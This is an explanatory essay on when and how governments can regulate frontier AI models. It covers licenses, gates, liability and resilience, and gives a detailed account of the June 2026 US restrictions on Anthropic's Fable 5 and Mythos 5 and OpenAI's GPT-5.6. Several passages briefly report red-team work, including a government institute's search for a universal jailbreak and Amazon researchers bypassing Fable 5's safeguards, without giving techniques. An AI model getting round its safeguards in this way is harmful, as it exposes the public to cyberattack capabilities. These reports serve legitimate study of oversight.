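# Regulating Frontier AI Before or After It Is Built: What Testing and Verification Bodies Can Decide

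## At what points in a model's life can a regulator step in?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or design a dangerous virus. Governments have therefore begun to make rules for these models and the companies that build them, called frontier developers, but have not settled when those rules should apply.

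Most products, such as ladders and accounting programs, can be designed and sold without anyone's permission, and their makers answer to a court or regulator if they do harm. Medicines and nuclear plants are regulated differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The debate over frontier AI is about which approach suits it. Under after-the-fact regulation, authorities act once a product is in use, through fines, lawsuits or withdrawal orders. Under a gate, a developer may not take a stated step until an outside body has made a required finding. Either approach must apply at some point in the model's life, and there are several possible points.

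### One model, from plan to update

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, divides development into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, building a usable system around the model, deployment, and later monitoring and updates. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example to follow through these stages because Anthropic published dates and reasons for several of its decisions.

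A regulator can first step in at the planning stage. A developer needs data, staff and a very large cluster of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. No model exists yet for anyone to access, and the company can still cancel the project. But the regulator also knows least at this stage. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation in a training run as a rough proxy for danger, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly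 fell below that threshold.

The developer then trains the model. In pre-training, it runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model for weeks or months to adjust the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. In post-training, it shapes the model's behavior with worked examples and rewards. Anthropic took several snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and also kept a "helpful only" version without the safeguards that stop a model from assisting with harm. At this stage a company can halt the run or delete a snapshot, but it cannot undo a theft. Smith (2024) warned in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster during training, which a rule about deployment would not prevent.

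Testing overlaps with training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested very strong general capabilities. The company gave the model to outside groups, some of them government organizations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Outside testers work on the developer's terms, and the developer can withdraw their access.

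The next point is internal deployment, when the company that made a model starts using it. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own infrastructure that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use of a model. Staff began using an early version of that model on February 24, 2026. A company can switch off an internal model in minutes, but this doesn't undo the work the model has already done. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can write to experimental code and start new training runs, so a flaw may already have passed into other software or the next model.

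On April 7 Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos Preview, after tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company offered it only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose this restriction, which was not required by its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds. A developer with a short list of known customers can still cut off any one of them.

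General release followed in early June, when Anthropic launched a newer model of the same class under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that pass risky questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to selected partners. A regulator asked to clear "the model" would have had to specify which version it meant, because the two posed different risks to the public despite having identical weights.

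Developers keep changing models after release, so a test result describes a model only as it was configured at the time. Anthropic said at launch that it would narrow Fable 5's filters as it learned which harmless requests they caught. Developers also retrain models on new data and connect them to new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicine with finance. Once a drug has shipped, nothing the manufacturer does will usually make it riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think frontier AI is more like finance, and Anthropic's plan for the Fable 5 filters supports their view.

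### Hosted models and open weights

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer of a hosted model like this can shut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it later restored. It can also ban a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. But it can't take back answers the model has already given, and a competitor may have used those answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation.

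Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights already released. Fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Safeguards also offer weak protection, because users can often remove refusal training with a small amount of further training. If a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework recommends shifting to defenses in the wider ecosystem.

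The useful moments for intervention therefore come earlier. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test the worst version an attacker could make from the weights, and they rate removing hazardous material from the training data among the most durable defenses. A capability the model never learned is hard to activate later, although a user can still supply the missing information while running it. They also describe staged release as a middle way. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through a hosted service. Both steps were reversible, and Z.AI published the weights only after them.

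Not every open release is dangerous. Tse and colleagues argue that one more open model adds little risk if comparable tools are already cheap and easy to get, and that outsiders can examine open weights far more thoroughly than a hosted service. The case for acting before release is strongest when an open model would match or pass the best closed ones.

### Where the main instruments fit

Regulators have six main instruments, and they attach to different points on this line.

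| Instrument | When it applies | What the developer must do | Can it keep a model from users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Before gathering chips, training or deploying | Obtain permission and keep to its conditions | Yes |
| Gate | Before one named step | Wait for an outside body's finding | Yes, until the finding arrives |
| Disclosure duty | On a calendar, or at release | Publish or file facts about models and practices | No |
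| Incident report | Within hours or days of an incident | Tell the authority what happened | No |
| Recall or withdrawal order | After release | Take the model out of service | Yes if hosted; open copies remain |
| Liability | After harm | Pay damages | No, though the prospect may deter |

Licenses are the most flexible of these. Smith, writing when licensing was a leading idea in Washington, showed how a license could apply at each stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. A government could instead require only the deployment license and refuse it if the company had trained the model carelessly. This would let the government regulate training without having to approve each training run.

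A gate is narrower because it covers a single step for a single model. Belfield describes two. Before training, a regulator might approve a run much as authorities now approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Before release, it might review independent test results and then either authorize deployment or require more tests or stronger safeguards. A gate could also fall between these points. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals that developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, finds the idea practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and who would judge the result. If the developer does both, the rule requires testing but does not create a gate.

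Disclosure and incident-reporting duties let the company decide whether to release a model. The state laws in force rely on these duties. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Disclosure duties can also cover unreleased models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what companies should reveal about models they deploy internally: their capabilities, how staff use them, the safety measures around them and who governs them. Companies could publish some of this information and report some privately to regulators. Incident reports come later, and their deadlines are short. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper gave the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours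 in New York.

Liability comes last, because a court can act only after an injury has occurred. Smith saw this as the main reason people had turned to licensing, since compensation would be worth little for some of the harms in question.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Most of these instruments depend on someone doing checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms for this checking that other writers use interchangeably.

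An evaluation measures what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to find a universal jailbreak for it, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made progress towards one during a brief testing period.

Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a company states how much computation it used to train a model, and an outsider with access to the records establishes whether the number is right. Checking the number does not show whether the model is safe.

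An audit is broader than either. The auditor examines a company's systems, practices and claims against a standard, using non-public information. An auditor looking at Anthropic's 24-hour review would read the records, interview the staff who ran it, and ask whether they had the authority to delay internal use and whether the company had followed its own policy. An evaluation of the finished model would reveal none of this. Audits also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

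### The power to test, to publish and to forbid

A proposal for "government testing of AI" can mean giving an official body the power to examine a model, to tell the public what it found, or to stop the developer from going ahead. The body can hold one of these powers without the others.

AISI's work on Fable 5 involved only the first. The institute tested the safeguards and found a weakness, and Anthropic went ahead with the release and reported the finding in its launch announcement. A less forthcoming company might have left it out. Brundage and colleagues observe that when assessors rely on private access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. A body that may publish on its own authority is in a stronger position, even if it cannot block a release, because customers, insurers and government buyers can act on its findings.

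The power to forbid a model can also belong to a different office from the power to test it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 stated that its section on frontier models did not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Ten days later the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the government's conduct a stark contradiction of the order. The conduct did not necessarily contradict the order legally, because the disclaimer covered only that section and not the government's other powers. That distinction probably does little to reassure a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing.

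### Two meanings of "after it is built"

Regulating AI "after it is built" could mean stepping in once the developer starts using a model or only once customers can. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for real work on February 24, and no customer had it during the six weeks before the company announced its limited release on April 7.

If "built" means trained, regulators could have tested the model or held it back during those weeks and still have acted after it was built. If it means released, they would have had to wait until April at the earliest. A compulsory test just before release comes after building under the first definition but before it under the second, so two people can endorse the same slogan and still disagree about that test, which is the only rule under discussion.

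The word "deploy" is also ambiguous in legal language. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The end of training is also hard to pinpoint. Anthropic's staff started with an early version in February, and Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep adjusting internal models, with no launch date to force a pause. A rule that applies "after training" would have to name an event that an inspector could recognize, such as the first wide use by staff.

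Whether regulating a model "after it is built" can work depends largely on whether the phrase means after training or after release. If the model is hosted and the main danger is misuse by customers, a regulator that acts after release can still order the service shut down and limit further damage. If the weights are open, the same order can't recover copies that people have already downloaded, so regulating afterwards is a serious option only between training and publication. If the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, the release date doesn't affect it.

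## When does regulating after release work, and when does it fail?

The main argument for regulating after release is that governments know too little to do it well any earlier. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people rarely know a technology's harmful effects early enough to avoid them. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation* (2012) reprints. By the time people can see the need, change is slow and expensive. In his example, engineers could easily have altered the car's design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Later generations could see the damage, but by then too many other things depended on the car.

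This problem, the Collingridge dilemma, doesn't settle whether to act early or late. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains that Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and advised people to favor decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Releasing a hosted AI model fits that description fairly well, since its developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Releasing open weights doesn't fit it at all. Croy objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't know how much to spend on it. But people can usually predict something. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and the effects of frontier AI are somewhere between the two.

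### Why early rules can miss

Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can collect it. A regulator of frontier AI has a similar problem because the developer knows how it trained the model and what its staff saw in early tests, while the regulator knows mostly what the developer files. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator that can't tell risky firms from safe ones has to set a single standard for all of them, and the best it can do is require the care that suits the average risk. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous firms spend too little. A threshold based on training computation is a standard of this kind, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could fall below it.

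Rules can also target the wrong risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen this several times with its own safety framework. When it commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, he said, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A law is much harder to revise than a company's own policy.

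Real use can expose faults that a developer's tests miss. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is good evidence for learning from use, but researchers could count the misses because sepsis is common and hospitals keep records. Use would provide little evidence about a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, because years without one would be almost equally likely whether or not the danger was real.

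Acting early also has drawbacks, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed requiring back doors in it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials correctly foresaw that criminals would use encryption, but not how much everyone else would need it. Courts and later administrations undid most of these actions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

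Some writers would therefore leave the models alone and regulate what people do with them. Lorica's default is to apply existing laws within each sector. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, also separates use from development. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks governments can regulate AI in lending, hiring or medical diagnosis, and already do. Development is harder to control because researchers publish the methods, anyone can rent the chips, and a file of weights takes seconds to copy. Koonin also doubts that safety tests before release would work, because the risks are many, people use models flexibly and the technology moves fast.

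Regulating uses makes sense when the user is a bank or hospital that can lose its license. It does much less to stop a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computer systems. Koonin's own proposal goes further than rules on use, and is closer to bank supervision than to relying on lawsuits after harm occurs. US developers would have to keep detailed records of capabilities, test findings and incidents. A government body would have access to these records and could require fixes before a problem became a public crisis.

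Whether regulating after release leaves more room for innovation, as its supporters often say, depends on how well the courts work. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) shows that when courts make mistakes, firms can't predict what they will owe, and some useful businesses never start. A safety standard set in advance can encourage activity if meeting it reduces or removes the risk of being sued, so a developer might prefer a clear test before release to unpredictable lawsuits afterward.

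### Resilience

The most developed alternative to a gate is resilience, the capacity of a system to take a shock and keep working. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on keeping models scarce.

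Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their precedent. Internet worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, but defenders adopted them too and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan would treat biology similarly. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

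Much of the work of resilience has to happen before any attack. This approach leaves the developer unrestricted and puts the burden of preparing on everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan say that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. But they oppose licenses and bans because a government that was serious about keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and might end up deciding what AI research people could publish.

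A government that relies on resilience needs hospitals and utilities to strengthen their defenses before the next dangerous model is released, but they don't control the release date. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record is underwhelming, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), finds that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life.

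Biology is the hardest case for regulating after release. Amodei notes that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders there, and Koonin points out that AI could help someone design dangerous sequences that screening against existing databases wouldn't detect. If so, AI may weaken screening, which is one of the defenses Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

### Four conditions for relying on liability

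Resilience limits the damage but doesn't give the developer a reason to be careful. Under after-the-fact regulation, that reason comes largely from liability. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or prior regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

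Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability, because the people who run an activity tend to understand it better than officials do. Frontier developers certainly know more about their models than any regulator, but Koonin says large neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them. Shavell also considered cases in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. If firms underestimate the danger, the threat of liability produces even less care than it otherwise would. This could easily happen with frontier AI, because an intelligence agency may know more than a developer about what hostile hackers are planning.

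Frontier AI differs most from ordinary products in whether the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. A large developer can pay for the harm from faulty code or bad chatbot advice, but it could not pay for a pandemic. Its market value is a poor guide to what victims would collect, because the share price would probably collapse in the same disaster.

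A developer might also never face a successful suit. According to Shavell, two common reasons are that the harm is hard to trace to its source and that it is spread thinly over many people. The victim of a cyberattack would have to identify the attacker and the model, then show that the model had made a difference. Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it. Open weights make tracing harder, since an attacker can run a modified copy on a private computer and leave the developer with no record.

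Cost, the last condition, favors liability in most industries. Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the harms in question. The bigger drawback of prior regulation is probably that it delays useful models.

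### A worked example

Shavell's model combines ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit in one formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the total of precautions and expected harm is as low as possible:

*x + p(x) × h*

Now let *y* be the assets a court could reach and *q* the chance that the firm has to pay. The firm keeps a different total as low as possible:

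*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

The term min(*h*, *y*) means whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets, because nobody can collect more than the firm has.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected cost to society is $500 million, so a $100 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But suppose the developer has only $50 billion in reachable assets and a 50% chance of being held liable. Its expected liability is 0.001 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $25 million. The precaution would cost the developer more than it saves, so the developer skips it.

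Changing the numbers shows which remedies would help:

| Reachable assets | Chance of having to pay | Damages if liable | Expected payment | Does the firm buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | $500 billion | $25 million | No |
| $50 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | $25 million | No |
| $50 billion | 100% | $500 billion | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | 50% | $500 billion | $100 million | Breaks even |
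| $500 billion | 50% | $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |

The second row applies a standard remedy for cases where firms sometimes escape suit. Shavell recommends dividing the damages by the chance of liability, which here doubles them to $1 trillion. The increase has no effect because the firm couldn't pay even the original $500 billion. Even if liability were certain, the firm would buy the precaution only if it had far more to lose.

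Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1 in 1,000 estimate. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that such odds can't be calculated because there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This uncertainty matters, because at odds of 1 in 10,000 the expected harm falls to $50 million and even society shouldn't buy the precaution. But the firm in the original example faces only 5% of the expected harm it creates, whatever the odds, so its incentive is just as distorted even when it's hard to say how much care is right.

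The example leaves out reputation, conscience and the fear of losing customers, which push a developer to take more care, and competition, which pushes it to take less. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns in *Preparing for Launch* that in the worst case, the risk to the public could far exceed private incentives to prevent misuse. The institute also accepts the criticism that licensing models above a computation threshold is brittle.

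Compulsory insurance would address the asset problem directly. A developer with $500 billion of cover would have the incentives in the bottom row if its premium reflected how careful it was. Lorica doubts that insurers could set a price with so little historical data. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and should run the same exercise for severe AI risks. That would help insurers estimate losses, but they also have to see what the developer is doing. Shavell shows that insurance weakens a firm's incentive to take care when insurers can't observe that care. An insurer would therefore want to inspect a model before release, much as a regulator would.

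In Shavell's model, combining regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of liability leads riskier firms to do more than the minimum. The exception is when firms are so unlikely to pay, or could pay so little, that liability no longer changes their behavior and only regulation can. Frontier AI includes both situations. Liability can handle a chatbot's bad advice, where the victim knows whom to sue and the company can pay, but it does little to deter firms from risking a catastrophe.

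### Harm that can't be undone

Fines, lawsuits and withdrawal orders work only if acting later still helps. Money can roughly make up for a ruined database, but not for deaths in a pandemic. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions assumed that mistakes would be small enough to correct. When one mistake could be enormous, the same advice favors checking first.

Supporters of waiting answer that restrictions are also hard to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new technology would bring another permanent expansion of government power over what people may build and publish. Koonin stresses that delay would postpone benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development. These drawbacks are serious, but they vary greatly with the rule. A test that holds up a model for three weeks delays its benefits by three weeks, while a ban delays them far longer. The US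 also eventually lifted its encryption controls, whereas no one can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading.

The strongest reply on open weights is that holding back one model achieves little if someone else will soon publish a similar one. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Koonin adds that a developer unhappy with its supervisors could move abroad or publish its weights. If they are right, a national approval requirement provides little more than extra time. A few months matter a good deal if software companies use them to fix the flaws a new model can find, but very little if nobody prepares. Liability would also be weaker in these cases, because a victim would have trouble suing a company overseas or an anonymous group that had posted the weights online.

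Rapid AI progress makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Amodei notes that models could barely program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code, while Congress can take several years to act. A lawsuit over one model could easily outlast several of its successors. Rapid progress also makes rules written in advance go out of date, as Koonin says of release tests. That is a good reason not to write a list of forbidden capabilities into law, but a weaker objection to letting a regulator examine each new model, because the regulator could change its tests without a new statute.

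Kapoor and Narayanan have long argued that AI changes the economy slowly, because organizations take time to adopt it. This gives regulators time to respond to many harms, including harms to workers. The delay doesn't help much with deliberate attacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for a company to reorganize around it.

### Why Amodei changed position

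Amodei accepted much of the case for waiting but later decided that it was time to stop waiting. In his June 2026 essay, he explains Anthropic's earlier policy by citing Hayek's point about knowledge and the Collingridge dilemma. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that the resulting evidence could be used to write narrower rules later.

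Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws convinced him that frontier models already threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, with serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not far behind. He now wanted outside testing to be compulsory for the most capable models and the government to have the power to block a release, and he compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft.

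The evidence that persuaded him came from Anthropic's own tests, not from harm to the public. Anthropic found the danger and restricted the model before most customers could use it. This suggests that testing can reveal what a model might do before it is in real use, at least for a capability that testers know to look for. It also shows how much depended on one company's choice.

Kapoor and Narayanan interpret Mythos Preview differently. They argue that language models build on decades of automated tools that were already far better than people at finding flaws, and that defenders coped with those tools without extraordinary government action. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because testing rules that a large company can easily afford may burden a smaller rival. That is a reason to examine his proposal carefully, though it doesn't explain why he would give the government power to block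 his own products.

Amodei did not ask for the strictest controls available. He writes that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He would leave those measures for later because it is hard to aim a rule at a danger before anyone knows what it looks like, which is also why he held back in 2024.

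## What happened when the US government restricted finished models in June 2026?

Days after Amodei published his essay, the US government forced his company, Anthropic, to take two models off the market, though not through the kind of process he had proposed. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back a model that was about to be released.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

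On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

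Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

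The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, although the letter did not explicitly order a shutdown.

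The two sides disagree about most of what was said that Friday. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls came only after officials had begged the company for hours (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. Anthropic said in a public statement that the letter gave no details either and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

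*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the evidence more fully. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Administration officials described a far more serious problem to FOX Business, a bypass that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

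Reporters also found reasons for the restrictions that had little to do with Amazon's discovery. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. The administration had approved 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic had later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

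These explanations call for different remedies. Anthropic could repair a filter or remove a customer, but it could not change the state of the government's computers. Because the letter contained no reasons, the company had to find out in negotiations which problem it was supposed to solve.

### The terms of the models' return

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Its letter also exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic from the license requirement (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

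Lutnick's letter reportedly recorded three undertakings by Anthropic, which Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* lists:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them without waiting to be asked;
- to work with the government on future releases;
- to notify the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic made broader promises in its own announcement. It said it would give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. The order that Commerce issued after release therefore led to an arrangement for testing later models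 before release. No statute required the arrangement, and it applied to only one company.

The technical fix was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the government, which had judged the earlier set too weak to leave on the market. But this is Anthropic's summary of the center's work, and the company had a strong incentive to present the results favorably.

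### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

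On June 26 OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT‑5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, named after the largest model in the series, the company wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. The law firm Steptoe puts the number at about 20 organizations, all approved by the White House, and notes that there was no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

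It is hard to tell from OpenAI's results whether GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like." On one benchmark of security skills, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. On Chromium and Firefox, however, Sol found bugs and some of the parts of an attack but never built a complete working attack by itself, as Mythos Preview had done against major browsers in April.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed in early July, about two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light." A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the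 executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary early-access system and ruled out mandatory clearance.

This seems right as a description of the law. OpenAI had received a request, not an order, and could have refused. But it had just watched its rival lose two products in one evening. Lutnick had also written publicly, days before the denial, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler came close to stating the threat openly. He answered that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be in these conditions,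 and it is difficult to argue that it is very voluntary. Anthropic had also given the government a preview, and this had not protected it.

### Is using a model an export?

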